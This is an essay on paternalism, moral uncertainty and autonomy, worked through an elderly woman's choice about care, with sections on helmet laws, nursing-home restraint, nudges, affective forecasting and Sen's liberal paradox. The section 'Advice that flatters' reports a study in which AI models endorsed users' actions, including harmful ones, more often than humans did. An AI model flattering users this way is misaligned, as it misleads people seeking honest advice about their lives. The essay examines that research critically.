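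Two of their examples concern welfare. Charlie firmly believes in hedonism but gives some credence to an objective list theory. He can enter an experience machine that would make his life slightly more pleasant but deprive him of real friendship and achievement. They think he should refuse even if hedonism is true, because he would be risking a great deal for very little. Rebecca is evenly split between hedonism and the theory that a good life consists in self-realisation. She can have a life of pleasure, a life of study, or a life with almost all of both, missing only one cocktail and one morning of contemplation. The mixed life is not the best on either theory, but it seems the sensible choice.

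The philosopher Brian Weatherson denies that uncertainty about welfare should guide people in this way. He gives the example of Bob, who thinks there is a small chance that looking at beautiful art is good for him even though it leaves him cold. Weatherson thinks Bob makes no mistake if he walks past a gallery. MacAskill and colleagues reply that a visit would take time Bob could spend enjoying himself elsewhere. But they think that if he had two equally long and easy routes home, and only one went past great buildings, he should take that one. This seems right, but it shows only that a possible benefit should break a tie. It is harder to say how much anyone should give up for such a benefit.

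When scores on different theories are comparable, they recommend maximising the expected score, which means multiplying each option's score on each theory by the credence in that theory and adding the results. They argue that uncertainty about values should be treated this way, as decision theorists usually treat uncertainty about facts, partly because people can't always tell which kind they have. Someone who wonders whether a chicken counts as a person may not know whether her doubt is about what chickens experience or about what makes a person, and it would be odd if she had to find out before deciding what to eat.

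All the scores and credences in the following table are invented.

| Theory | Credence | Home | Monitored home | Care home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | 0.3 | 50 | 55 | 70 |
| Desire theory | 0.3 | 80 | 65 | 20 |
| Objective list | 0.4 | 60 | 65 | 50 |
| Expected score | | 63 | 62 | 47 |

Home scores 0.3 × 50 + 0.3 × 80 + 0.4 × 60, or 63, and narrowly wins. Only desire theory ranks it first, but the gap between her best and worst options is 60 points on desire theory, compared with 20 on hedonism and 15 on the objective list. With these scores, home beats the monitored home whenever the credence in desire theory is above 0.25, however the rest is divided.

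A simpler rule is to follow the most probable theory, which for her is the objective list, so she should choose the monitored home. But this rule depends on how one counts theories. She might notice that the objective list has two versions, which agree about her case but disagree about whether knowledge matters more than friendship. If she gives each version a credence of 0.2, hedonism and desire theory tie for first place, and the objective list loses its influence even though she is as confident in it as before.

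Rebecca could instead choose the option most likely to be best. That is again the monitored home, with a probability of 0.4, and splitting the list makes no difference. But this rule doesn't depend on how much better or worse the options are. If she followed it, she would reject the life with almost all of both goods, because that life is certain not to be the best.

### Whether the theories share a unit

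The expected scores depend on the assumption that a point means the same amount of welfare on every theory. Within one theory, a score has a fairly clear meaning. On hedonism, the monitored home is a quarter of the way from home to the care home, so it is as good as a gamble with a one-in-four chance of the care home and a three-in-four chance of home. Doubling all the hedonist's scores would leave every such comparison unchanged, but the expected scores would become 78 for home, 78.5 for the monitored home and 68 for the care home, which would put the monitored home first. If the hedonist's scores were five times their original size, the care home would come first with 131 points, against 128 for the monitored home and 123 for home. Any of the three options can therefore come first, depending on the choice of unit.

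The right unit is hard to find by looking for a case on which the theories agree. MacAskill and colleagues show this with two fairly similar theories: utilitarianism, which counts everyone's gains equally, and prioritarianism, which gives more weight to gains for people who are worse off. Both imply that saving two identical lives is twice as good as saving one, so one could use the value of saving a life to set the exchange rate between them. Suppose each person saved gets nine more years, and prioritarians value a life by the square root of its length. Saving a 16-year-old is worth 9 units to a utilitarian and 1 to a prioritarian, since the square root rises from 4 to 5. Saving a 64-year-old is still worth 9 to the utilitarian but only about half a unit to the prioritarian. Using the older person's life instead of the younger person's therefore nearly doubles the exchange rate.

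When theories share no unit, they recommend giving each theory "equal say" by rescaling its scores to have the same variance, a measure of how spread out they are. The rescaling subtracts a theory's average score from each of its scores and divides the result by the standard deviation, the square root of the variance. On hedonism, home, the monitored home and the care home then score about −0.98, −0.39 and 1.37. On desire theory, they score about 0.98, 0.39 and −1.37. Since the two theories have equal credence, these opposite scores cancel out and the ranking depends only on the objective list theory. The final scores are about 0.11 for home, 0.43 for the monitored home and −0.53 for the care home.

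The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed a simpler way to rescale, which scores the best option on each theory as 1 and the worst as 0. The monitored home again scores highest, with 0.70 against 0.57 for home and 0.30 for the care home. MacAskill and colleagues prefer equal variance because Lockhart's method gives too much influence to theories that put nearly every option at the very top or bottom.

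The verdict for the woman therefore depends on whether a point is the same amount of welfare on each theory, which the shared scale from 0 to 100 does not establish. If it is, less is at stake for her on the objective list than on desire theory, rescaling discards that information, and home should win. If the theories have no common unit, the one-point lead for home means nothing, and equal variance is a reasonable way to decide.

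Rescaling can also make the verdict depend on options that nobody would choose. Suppose a social worker mentions a second, dismal care home, which scores 0 on hedonism, 20 on desire theory and 0 on the objective list. After rescaling over all four options, home without sensors scores about 0.70 and home with them 0.67, so learning about a care home she would never choose gives the woman a reason to take down the sensors. Rescaling over every conceivable option would avoid this, but nobody could do the calculation. MacAskill and colleagues tentatively accept the odd result and rescale over the available options.

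### Enormous stakes and the moral parliament

Maximising the expected score can also let an improbable theory determine the choice. If the woman has a credence of 0.01 in a theory on which leaving her home would be a million points worse than staying, that theory adds 10,000 points to the case for staying, while none of the other theories separates any two options by more than 60. In an example from the philosopher Brian Hedden, someone is unsure whether total or average happiness matters, and treats a unit of each as equal. She could raise the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion while halving average happiness. If she maximises expected value, she will do it unless she is more than 99.9999999916% confident that the average is what matters.

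Rescaling each theory's scores to the same variance prevents a theory with low credence from dominating the result because its numbers are large. With three options and a variance of 1, a theory with a credence of 0.01 can add at most about 0.014 to any option's total score, however large its original numbers were. But rescaling answers the problem only for theories without a common unit. Some philosophers instead accept that an unlikely theory can dominate, since expected value has the same implication when people are uncertain about facts.

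A different answer is the moral parliament. The philosopher Bostrom (2009) sketched it informally, calling it "a kind of metaphor" that was probably not exactly correct. Newberry and Ord (2021) develop it in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*. They imagine a parliament inside one person's head, where each theory has delegates in proportion to the person's credence in it. The delegates bargain and then vote. They believe that each option's chance of winning will equal its share of the votes, so even a large bloc has a reason to bargain with a small one. In fact, the option with the most votes wins.

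The woman's parliament would have 30 hedonists, 30 desire theorists and 40 objective list theorists. If each bloc voted for its favourite, the delegates would expect a 30% chance of the care home, a 30% chance of home and a 40% chance of the monitored home. That gamble is worth 58 points to the hedonists, 56 to the desire theorists and 59 to the list theorists. The monitored home would score 55, 65 and 65, so only the hedonists would prefer the gamble. The other delegates therefore have a reason to offer them something better that wasn't in the table, such as the monitored home plus three afternoons a week at the care home's lunch club. If that scored 62, 66 and 68, every bloc would prefer it to the gamble. The delegates need no common unit to reach this compromise, because each compares the options only on their own theory.

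A theory can't get more delegates by attaching higher stakes to everything, which limits how far it can dominate, but the parliament has other problems. If three theories of equal credence rank three options in rotation, so that each option comes first, second and third once, a majority will prefer the first option to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first. Separate votes on the sensors, the care home and the sale of the house could also lead to a series of decisions that is worse on every theory than some other series. A single vote on the rest of her life would avoid this, but nobody could work out the result. Newberry and Ord think that some such problem is hard to avoid. They cite the philosopher Nick Beckstead's result that any approach to uncertainty must be too reckless, too timid or inconsistent across choices.

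The parliament also has no agreed rules. Different voting rules can reproduce most of the other methods, including following the most probable theory. In *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2024) replace the metaphor with formal bargaining theory, which is more exact.

### Doubts about the method

If people should account for uncertainty about theories, it seems they should also account for uncertainty about how to do so, and so on without end. MacAskill and colleagues reply that nobody has infinitely many doubts. A person who is unsure which theory is true can follow a method for handling that uncertainty. If she doubts the method too, she can use a rule for choosing methods, and so on until she reaches a level she doesn't doubt. They add that anyone with a theory of rational choice faces the same problem.

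This shows that the regress will usually end, but not that it will end in a useful answer. The woman may be unsure whether to use plain expected scores, which favour home, or equal variance, which favours the monitored home. Giving each method a credence of 0.5 doesn't settle the matter, because the problem of units arises again between the methods, and she would need to know how a one-point lead on the first compares with a lead of 0.32 on the second.

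Another objection is that the woman's right to choose can't be expressed as a score. The table doesn't establish who decides. She can use it to think about her own good, but the table alone doesn't justify her daughter in moving her against her will.

One could add a theory on which overriding her is wrong. If it gives overriding her an enormous negative score, it will dominate the other theories, but with a modest score, a large enough benefit could justify violating her right, which people who believe in rights usually deny. MacAskill and colleagues include theories that only rank options by scoring each option according to how many others it beats. This avoids making up a number for how wrong overriding her is, but the other theories can still outweigh the right. Someone who is certain that she has a right to decide should keep it out of the calculation and use the scores only for advice,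 but this simple solution isn't available to someone who only thinks she probably has that right.

Whose credences go into the table also matters. The woman's children may be far more confident in hedonism than she is. In *Moral uncertainty and public justification*, Barrett and Schmidt contrast a person deciding under her own uncertainty with a society whose members disagree. In such a society, some liberals hold that the state may act only in ways it can justify to all reasonable people. A council that used its own credences to decide how the woman should live would need a justification of this kind.

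### Preferring options that can be reversed

People who are unsure what is good for them have a reason to choose options they can undo, because they may learn something. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there is a 20% chance the woman would love the care home, in which case its expected score would be 80, and an 80% chance she would not, in which case it would be 38.75. The average is 47, as in the table, and that is her expected score if her family sells the house before she moves. But if she keeps the house and tries the care home for six weeks, she can stay if she loves it and otherwise go home, where her expected score is 63. Her expected score is then 0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 63, or 66.4. As long as the upset and expense of the trial lower her score by less than 3.4 points, the trial is better than either staying at home or moving for good.

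Pluralists can favour a trial too, since she may find that the options she thought were on a par are not.

Reversibility is only one consideration, and staying at home doesn't guarantee it. A broken hip could leave her unable to live alone, and a good care home might have no place for her next year. At 84, she also can't get back a year spent waiting for more information. The sensors are the easiest change to reverse. She could try them for a month and take them down if she felt watched, which may be a better way to choose between home with and without monitoring than arguing over a one-point difference.

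## Do people choose well when their safety is at stake?

Mill thought adults usually judge their own interests better than outsiders do, while Conly thinks they often defeat their own goals. Researchers can test part of this disagreement, but they need a standard for choosing well. Some count deaths and broken bones. Others ask people how happy they are, or check whether people did what an official or a group of strangers thought sensible. Researchers can count deaths without a theory of welfare, but they need one to judge how much it is worth to ride without a helmet or live another year at home.

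### Motorcycle helmets

American states have changed their helmet laws so often that researchers can compare the same state with and without one. According to *Motorcycle helmet effectiveness in reducing head, face and brain injuries*, the federal government began using highway funds to reward states for such laws in 1967, and by 1975 all but two states required every rider to wear a helmet. Many later repealed or narrowed their laws. Florida did so in 2000, Pennsylvania in 2003 and Michigan in 2012, and in all three states researchers found more deaths and hospital stays afterwards. Louisiana repealed its law in 1999 and restored it in 2004. Deaths rose after the repeal, and the death rate did not return to its old level after the law was restored.

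Helmet laws clearly affect whether riders wear helmets. *Federally mandating motorcycle helmets in the United States* describes substantial increases in helmet use where states required helmets for everyone, and substantial decreases where they stopped. The number of lives saved is harder to estimate. According to *Repeal of the Pennsylvania motorcycle helmet law*, 134 people died in motorcycle crashes in Pennsylvania in 2002 and 205 in 2005, a rise of 53%. The same article cites a federal estimate that a helmet reduces a rider's chance of dying in a crash by 37%. If that is right, going from every rider wearing a helmet to none wearing one would raise deaths by 59%, assuming the crashes stayed the same. For reduced helmet use alone to explain a 53% rise, about nine riders in ten would have had to stop wearing a helmet.

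That seems unlikely, so something else probably contributed. Perhaps more people were riding, or the riders who gave up their helmets were the ones most likely to crash. Deaths were also rising nationwide, from 3,244 in 2002 to more than 4,500 in 2010. Helmets alone may not explain the change in California either. Deaths there fell by 37.5% after the state required helmets, about what one would expect if nobody had worn one before. Some riders surely had, so the law may also have discouraged people from riding. If so, it saved some lives by keeping people from rides they would have enjoyed.

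Deaths rose when states dropped their helmet laws and fell when California adopted one, and it is obvious how helmets protect heads. It is reasonable to conclude that the laws save lives, though these before-and-after comparisons can't show precisely how many. *Fact and Fiction Regarding Motorcycle Helmet Use, Associated Injuries, and Related Costs* gives a federal estimate that helmets saved 1,829 riders in 2008 and could have saved another 823 if everyone had worn one.

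By the standard of these studies, a rider chooses well if he avoids death and injury. Many riders who had worn helmets for years stopped when the law allowed it, which suggests that they disliked wearing them but doesn't show whether they judged the risk correctly. Some may have thought that helmets make no difference in a serious crash, and a soft paternalist would want to correct them. Others may have known the figures and still preferred to ride without a helmet. Researchers can't tell the two groups apart by counting deaths, but they could survey riders, asking them to estimate the risk, telling them the actual figure and seeing who changes his mind about wearing a helmet.

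### Restraint in nursing homes

Helmet laws protect people as well as restricting them, but some restrictions may offer no protection. Nursing homes in many countries use belts and bed rails, mainly to stop residents falling. *Development methods of guidelines and documents with recommendations on physical restraint reduction* reports clear evidence that these devices don't reduce falls or injuries from falls. Residents can get trapped in them or be strangled, and may also lose mobility and well-being. Homes also differ greatly in how often they restrain people, and neither their residents' condition nor their staffing explains the difference, which suggests that need alone doesn't determine who is restrained.

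Comparing restrained and unrestrained residents would be misleading, because staff tend to restrain people who already move badly, think less clearly or seem likely to fall. Residents in belts could therefore fall more than others even if the belts did some good. *Evaluation of an evidence-based guidance on the reduction of physical restraints* (Haut, Köpke and colleagues, 2009) describes a German trial that avoided this problem by randomly assigning whole nursing homes to a programme for reducing restraint or to standard information. The programme trained nurses and gave written material to relatives and legal guardians. Köpke and colleagues published the results in *JAMA* in 2012. According to *Implementation of a multicomponent intervention to prevent physical restraints*, the plan for a larger follow-up in 120 homes with about 10,800 residents, the earlier trial proved the programme effective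 and safe.

Other trials provide weaker evidence. Huizing, Hamers and colleagues (2006), in *Short-term effects of an educational intervention on physical restraint use*, tested staff training on 167 Dutch residents with dementia. But they randomised only five wards rather than individual residents, so one ward with an unusually cautious head nurse could greatly affect the result. A later review, *The Effectiveness of Educational Training or Multicomponent Programs*, also found that current evidence doesn't support using restraints to prevent falls.

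The standard is again physical safety, but here the dispute about welfare hardly matters. If a home can use fewer belts without more people getting hurt, its residents gain some freedom and comfort, and it is hard to think of a theory of welfare on which that is bad for them. The trials tested programmes for whole homes, not the effect of a belt on a particular person, so they don't rule out that a belt sometimes protected someone.

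The trials compared nursing homes with each other, not with private houses, and nobody is proposing to tie the woman in the care case to a chair. Still, the trials give her children a reason to ask how the care home prevents falls. If it relies mostly on residents staying in their chairs, the children shouldn't count on her being safer there.

### How far nudges move people

Advocates of nudges often argue that small changes in how options are presented have large effects on what people choose. If so, a person's choice may depend less on her than on the form she filled in. Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2022), in *The effectiveness of nudging*, combined more than 200 studies with over two million participants and estimated the average effect at 0.43 standard deviations (0.45 in the version first published). With an effect that large, the average nudged person would do more of what the designer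 wanted than about two-thirds of the people who weren't nudged.

This average is probably far too high, because researchers are more likely to write up trials that worked, and journals are more likely to publish them. Small trials make the problem worse, since they reach statistical significance mainly when chance has exaggerated the effect. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalysed the same data with several statistical models of this bias. The average fell to 0.04, with a plausible range from 0 to 0.14. The average for health nudges fell from 0.31 to 0.01. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, used three other corrections and got averages between −0.01 and 0.08. They were less pessimistic about a few interventions, including defaults.

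Some nudges may work even if the average effect is zero, and both teams said that effects vary a great deal. Replication Index's blog post *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) argues that the corrected averages are near zero because the models assume that true effects follow a symmetrical bell curve. About 91% of the published effects are positive, so under that assumption many negative results must be missing. But negative results may be scarce because most nudges do very little, a few do a lot, and hardly any backfire. The published data can't show which explanation is right. The post estimates that the true effects behind the positive results average 0.37, with a range from 0.14 to 0.60.

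The point about symmetry is a good one, but the estimate is less useful than it looks, because a council has to pick a nudge before knowing whether the nudge will work. If a large set of nudges had effects that averaged zero, with a standard deviation of 0.5, the ones that worked would still average 0.4, because that average leaves out the worse half.

Much of this guesswork is unnecessary when the records include failed trials. In *RCTs to scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2022) obtained every trial run by two American nudge units, teams that test nudges for governments, and analysed 126 trials covering 23 million people. Nudges raised the share of people who did what the designer wanted by an average of 8.7 percentage points in trials from academic journals, but by 1.4 points in the nudge units' trials. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication, made worse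 by small samples. They attribute most of the rest to differences between the nudges, since academics more often used face-to-face contact and governments more often sent letters.

In one of the academic trials, according to the research blog Data Colada, shoppers who were told that organic and ordinary bananas cost the same went from choosing organic 25% of the time to 76%. The shoppers weren't randomly assigned to hear this. Leaving out that paper lowers the academic average from 8.7 points to 6.4.

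In their working paper, DellaVigna and Linos (2020) also asked people to predict the nudge units' results. The median forecast was 4 percentage points, nearly three times the true figure, though people who designed nudges for a living predicted 1.95. This is relevant to whether planners judge better than the public. Experience seems to have helped the practitioners, and many of the other forecasters had probably learned about nudges from published successes.

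Later work supports the same conclusion. *A Meta-Meta-Analysis of Behavior Change Interventions* (Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues, 2025) pooled 269 meta-analyses, covering 6,327 randomised trials on health, money and sustainability. Correcting for publication bias reduced the average effect from 0.173 to 0.063. Both averages also include incentives and training, so they aren't estimates for nudges alone.

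In all these studies, choosing well means doing what the designer intended, such as getting a vaccine or saving more, so the results don't show that people were better off. The nudge units' average effect is also small. If the council wrote to 1,000 people over 80 suggesting a pendant alarm, that average implies that about 14 more of them would get one. This would be worth the postage, but it gives little support to the idea that people's choices are easily manipulated. *Emotion Beyond Bias* adds that a nudge's success depends on whether people already wanted the option. Someone who defers to people's choices can welcome this finding, while someone who wants to protect them may conclude, as Conly does, that mild measures won't be enough.

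Defaults are harder for the deferential view to explain. DellaVigna and Linos excluded defaults, so the 1.4-point average doesn't cover posting the alarm to everyone who doesn't refuse it. If many more people kept an alarm they hadn't asked for, Sugden's worry about unstable preferences would also count against treating their choices as evidence.

### Predicting one's own feelings

The woman says she would hate the care home. Psychologists call a prediction like this an affective forecast. According to *Do We Know What We Enjoy?*, people usually know whether an experience will be pleasant or unpleasant, but they tend to overestimate how strongly and how long they will feel that way. So she is probably right that she would be unhappy on the day she moved, but she may be wrong about how she would feel six months later.

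People make similar mistakes about illness. *Decision-making strategies* describes two comparisons on a scale where 0 is death and 1 is perfect health. Dialysis patients rated their quality of life at 0.56, while people who weren't on dialysis guessed 0.39. People with a colostomy rated theirs at 0.92, while people without one guessed 0.80. The gap shrinks when researchers first ask the healthy participants to think about how they might adapt.

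When healthy people imagine having a disability, they concentrate on what would change and forget the friends, meals and television programmes that wouldn't. They also underestimate how well people adapt. Patients could be using the rating scale differently too, since someone who has been very ill may call an ordinary afternoon a 9. *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation* accepts that this happens but cites research suggesting that it can't be the main reason patients rate their lives higher than healthy people expect.

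Another weakness is that these comparisons are between different people, and the patients who are coping worst may be too ill to answer. *Asymmetric affective forecasting errors and their correlation with subjective well-being* quotes a complaint that much of the early research recorded people's forecasts without checking how they later felt. A better design asks the same person twice, as that paper does using a German survey that records the life satisfaction people expect and what they later report. *Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life* (Moeck, Grewal and colleagues, 2026) points out that several earlier studies concerned specific and often rare events, such as election results. A move into care is rare too, but people live with it every day afterwards, so forecasts about elections may be a poor guide to it.

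Still, errors of this size could matter. The dialysis patients' rating was more than two-fifths higher than the outsiders' guess, while in the hedonist's calculation for the care case, one-eighth more enjoyment a year in care was enough to make moving the better option.

Her children can't simply conclude that she should move, however, because the same bias affects their own forecasts. They may be wrong about how miserable she would be with a walking frame after a broken hip, and predicting someone else's feelings is harder than predicting your own. If everyone exaggerates the misery of whatever they fear, she should discount her dread of the care home and they should discount their dread of the fracture. They needn't discount the risk that a fall will kill her, because people can't adapt to death, and the same applies to the motorcyclist's risk of being killed.

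*Transformative Experiences, Cognitive Modelling and Affective Forecasting* explains that forecasting research measures how well people predict their own happiness. The research is therefore most useful to a hedonist. An objective list theorist may think that the people who guessed 0.39 for dialysis predicted mood badly but did not necessarily misjudge welfare. On that view, a resident who has lost her garden may be worse off without it, even though she no longer misses it and feels better than she expected to.

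### Advice that flatters

People increasingly ask AI systems for personal advice, which could make their choices better informed, but not if the system approves of whatever they already want to do. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested 11 AI models on 11,587 prompts and ran three experiments with 2,405 participants.

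They report that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, but this figure appears to be a gap in percentage points. It covers two sets of prompts, as Stanford (2026) confirms in its own account of the study. One set was 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers chose only cases in which the community had blamed the writer, so the human rate was zero and a relative increase can't be calculated. The models sided with the writer in 51% of these cases. The other set was general requests for advice, where human responses endorsed what the person was doing 39% of the time and the models' rate was reported as 48% higher. If that is also a gap in percentage points, the models endorsed the user about 87% of the time, not 58%.

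A third set contained 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as lying or forging a signature, and the models endorsed 47% of them. About 12% of these statements concerned self-harm and 8% health risks, according to an earlier preprint (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). The 47% is an average over all the categories, so it doesn't show how often the models approved of people endangering themselves. The researchers tested the models between March and August 2025, according to the preprint, and newer ones may flatter people more or less.

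In the most realistic experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI system over eight turns. The researchers had instructed the system either to approve or to disapprove of what each participant had done. On a seven-point scale, people who received approval rated themselves 1.04 points more "in the right" and 0.49 points less willing to apologise or make amends. They also trusted the system more and were more willing to use it again. In a separate experiment with imagined conflicts, the advice had much the same effect on people's judgement whether they believed it came from a human or an AI.

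This is good evidence that advice changes people's judgement, but weaker evidence that flattery makes it worse. The experiment compared approval with disapproval, so some of the difference may come from the critical version making people feel guilty. The researchers found it hard to include a neutral version, because participants often took neutral answers as approval. For the imagined conflicts, choosing well meant agreeing with a crowd on Reddit. The real conflicts had no verdict to compare against, and some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. All the participants lived in the United States, and the conflicts were about things like leaving someone out, not physical danger.

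The study therefore bears only indirectly on safety. It bears most clearly on the argument that a person's choice is evidence of what is good for her. If the woman asks a flattering system whether she should stay at home and gets a yes, the confidence she gains isn't further evidence that staying is good for her. Her daughter could ask the same system whether to hide the sensors, and she might well get a yes too.

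### What would change each side's mind

None of these studies compares people like the woman who live in a care home with similar people who live at home. A useful trial would recruit competent people over 80 who have fallen and are willing to try either option. It would randomly assign half of them to a good care home for six months and keep their houses ready for them. Researchers would count deaths and fractures, ask everyone about their mood each week, and record where people chose to live at the end.

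If the residents had as many fractures as the people at home, anyone who wants to move the woman for her safety would lose their main argument. If the residents had far fewer, were happier than they had expected and mostly decided to stay, her refusal would be much harder to defend by saying that she knows best. But people who flatly refuse to move wouldn't join such a trial, and she might be one of them. The results would be hardest to interpret if residents broke fewer bones, enjoyed life less and went home, because both sides would agree about the effects of moving and still disagree about whether it was worth it.

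Someone who would let riders decide whether to wear a helmet should doubt that position if most riders underestimate the danger and, once they know the figures, say they would want a helmet law. Someone who defends the law as a way to help riders reach their own goals should doubt that defence if riders still choose not to wear a helmet after learning the figures and thinking about them calmly. A perfectionist could accept that finding and still support the law. Similarly, someone who thinks the woman has a right to decide could accept every result in favour of the care home and still leave the decision to her.

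## Is autonomy part of welfare, a means to it, or a limit on promoting it?

Even a perfect trial of care homes would not show how much it matters that the woman in the care case chooses where to live. Choosing might be good for her in itself. It might be useful because people who run their own lives tend to be happier or healthier. Or her choice might limit what others may do to her, however much good it would do. Someone can believe all three, but each makes different facts relevant to whether her children may overrule her.

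### Three roles

The philosopher James Griffin, in *Well-Being* (1986), counted deciding one's own course through life among the things that make a life good, alongside accomplishment, understanding, enjoyment and deep personal relations. Suppose the woman's daughter can predict every decision her mother would make about meals, visitors and bedtimes, and quietly makes each one first. The mother's days go exactly as they would have, and she never notices. A hedonist has to say that she has lost nothing, but on Griffin's view she has lost something, because she no longer runs her life.

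On this view, safety and choice both count toward her welfare, and a large enough gain in one can make up for a loss of the other. If the care home would give her three more years, new friends and less pain, moving could be better for her even though she would make fewer of her own decisions. Being managed may make her miserable, which hedonists also count as a loss, but it may also be bad for her apart from the misery, and the two losses should be counted separately.

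Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom*, also treats autonomy as part of a good life, but he thinks it takes more than being left alone. He imagines a man trapped in a pit for the rest of his life, free to decide only such things as when to eat and when to scratch his ear. He also imagines a woman on a small island who is hunted by a fierce animal and can never think about anything except escaping it. Neither is autonomous, because the man's choices are all trivial and the woman's are all about survival. A care home where residents choose between two puddings is a little like the pit, and a house where an old woman plans every trip to the bathroom around her fear of falling is a little like the island. So counting autonomy as part of welfare doesn't automatically favour staying at home.

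Raz adds that autonomy is valuable only when people use it to pursue something worthwhile, and that it matters so much to us partly because our societies are organised around individual choice. Feinberg holds that adults are sovereign over their own lives whether or not their pursuits are worthwhile, and whatever kind of society they live in.

On a consequentialist reading of Mill, autonomy is mainly a means to welfare, so evidence that people like the woman do better when someone else decides for them would count against deferring to her. Scholars dispute whether Mill saw autonomy only this way. The title of his chapter on individuality calls individuality "one of the elements of well-being", which seems closer to Griffin's view.

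Feinberg treats autonomy as a limit on promoting welfare, since on his view no gain in her welfare would entitle her children to move her. Nozick held a similar view of rights in general. A Pomona College page on his work illustrates it with a sheriff who could save more innocent lives by killing one innocent person. If rights were goals, the sheriff would compare how many people would die in each case. Nozick treats rights as "side-constraints", which rule out some ways of pursuing a goal, so the sheriff may not kill. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick*, he opposed all paternalistic legislation and would have objected to motorcycle helmet laws because he thought the state should have no right to interfere with a rider's choice to risk injury.

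Whether autonomy is a goal or a constraint matters even to someone who cares only about autonomy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that locking the woman indoors for three icy winter months would cut her chance of a disabling fracture from 20% to 10%, and that a fracture would leave her dependent on others for three years. Locking her in would take away 3 months of running her own life but save her an expected 3.6 months of dependence. Her son should therefore lock the door if the aim is to give her as much autonomy as possible, but not if she has a right to go out.

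The holder of a right can also waive it. If the woman is tired of the subject and asks her daughter to decide, her daughter violates no right by deciding. If deciding for oneself is part of welfare, the woman may still have given up something good, though she chose to give it up.

### Sen's theorem

Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, proved that respecting autonomy can leave everyone with an outcome they like less than another they could have had. If autonomy mattered only because it gets people what they want, this should never happen. The liberties he had in mind were modest, such as having pink walls when most of the community would like them white, or sleeping on your back when most people think you should sleep on your belly.

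Sen asked whether any method of turning individual preferences into a choice for society could meet three conditions:

1. The method works whatever preferences people have.
2. If everyone prefers one outcome to another, society ranks it higher. Economists call this the Pareto principle, after Vilfredo Pareto.
3. At least two people each have some personal matter to decide, meaning a pair of outcomes that society must rank as that person does.

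Amartya Sen's example has one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* and two people, Prude and Lewd. Either Prude reads it (a), Lewd reads it (b), or nobody does (c). Prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would like to read it, but would rather Prude read it, because he would enjoy Prude's discomfort even more.

| | Prude | Lewd |
|---|---|---|
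| Best | c (nobody reads) | a (Prude reads) |
| Middle | a (Prude reads) | b (Lewd reads) |
| Worst | b (Lewd reads) | c (nobody reads) |

Outcomes a and c differ only in whether Prude reads the book. That is his business, and he prefers not to, so society must rank c above a. Outcomes b and c differ only in whether Lewd reads it, and he wants to, so society must rank b above c. But Prude and Lewd both prefer a to b, so by the Pareto principle society must rank a above b. Society then ranks a above b, b above c and c above a, so there is no best choice.

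The book is one example, but the theorem requires a proof that every way of assigning two such liberties fails for some set of preferences. In the example, the two personal pairs, a and c for Prude and b and c for Lewd, share one outcome, and any other two pairs that share one outcome fail in the same way. If both people had the final say over the same pair, the assignment would fail whenever they disagreed about it. In the remaining case, the pairs share no outcome. Suppose the first person decides between w and x, and the second between y and z. The first ranks the four outcomes z, w, x, y from best to worst, and the second ranks them x, y, z, w. The first person's liberty puts w above x, and both prefer x to y. The second person's liberty puts y above z, and both prefer z to w, which completes the cycle.

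So no method can meet all three conditions. Society must therefore sometimes choose between letting people decide their own affairs and giving them what they unanimously prefer. The proof doesn't imply that these aims conflict often. If Lewd cared more about reading the book than about shocking Prude, he would rank b above a, and the cycle would disappear. The theorem is about preferences, so it bears on welfare only if getting what you prefer is good for you.

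The problem can also arise between people who are kinder than busybodies like Prude and Lewd. Suppose the woman and her frail sister share a house, and the council offers them one pendant alarm. The woman hates alarms and would like nobody to wear it, but she would rather wear it herself than watch her sister become a patient. Her sister wants the alarm, but she worries more about the woman than about herself and would rather the woman had it. Their rankings are the same as Prude's and Lewd's. If each decides only whether she herself wears the alarm, the sister will wear it, although both would prefer the woman to wear it.

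### Gibbard, Nozick and Sen on the paradox

The obvious solution is for the sisters to agree that Prude will read the book and Lewd will not, an outcome they both prefer. Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, defends a reply of this kind by the philosopher Allan Gibbard, who argued that people should be able to trade their rights or give them up. Forbidding the bargain in the name of liberty looks paternalistic, since the freedom to make contracts is one of the oldest liberal rights.

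One of Sen's three objections was that it is hard to justify a system in which personal rights always give way to the Pareto principle. Chang answers that a right gives way only when the person who holds it cares more about something else. Another was that such a deal would be difficult to enforce, because Lewd can't be sure that Prude will read the book once he has it. This is true, but an outcome can be better even if people can't reach it.

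Sen's third objection is that Prude or Lewd might believe in minding his own business and refuse to trade. On one meaning of "prefer", the man who refuses doesn't prefer a to b after all, so the conflict disappears. Sen resisted this conclusion because he wanted to measure utility by happiness, or by a person's own idea of their well-being, and both men might be happier with a even though one of them turns it down. Chang replies that the Pareto principle loses its moral force if someone it is supposed to benefit would rather, all things considered, go without the benefit.

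This exchange matters more for the care case than the book does. As long as the woman prefers to stay at home, her family can't say that everyone prefers her to move, so her right doesn't conflict with the Pareto principle as economists usually state it. But if everyone, including her, would be happier if she moved, a Pareto principle based on happiness would support moving her, and her right to refuse would conflict with it. Chang's reply seems right here, at least if the woman understands what she is turning down, because unanimity is persuasive when nobody is left to object, and she does object.

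Nozick's solution was to keep rights out of society's ranking. People first exercise their rights, which fixes some features of the world, and society then chooses among the possibilities that remain. Once Prude chooses not to read the book and Lewd chooses to read it, society has nothing left to rank. This gives a definite answer, but both of them still prefer option a to the result. Nozick accepts that rights can lead to such outcomes.

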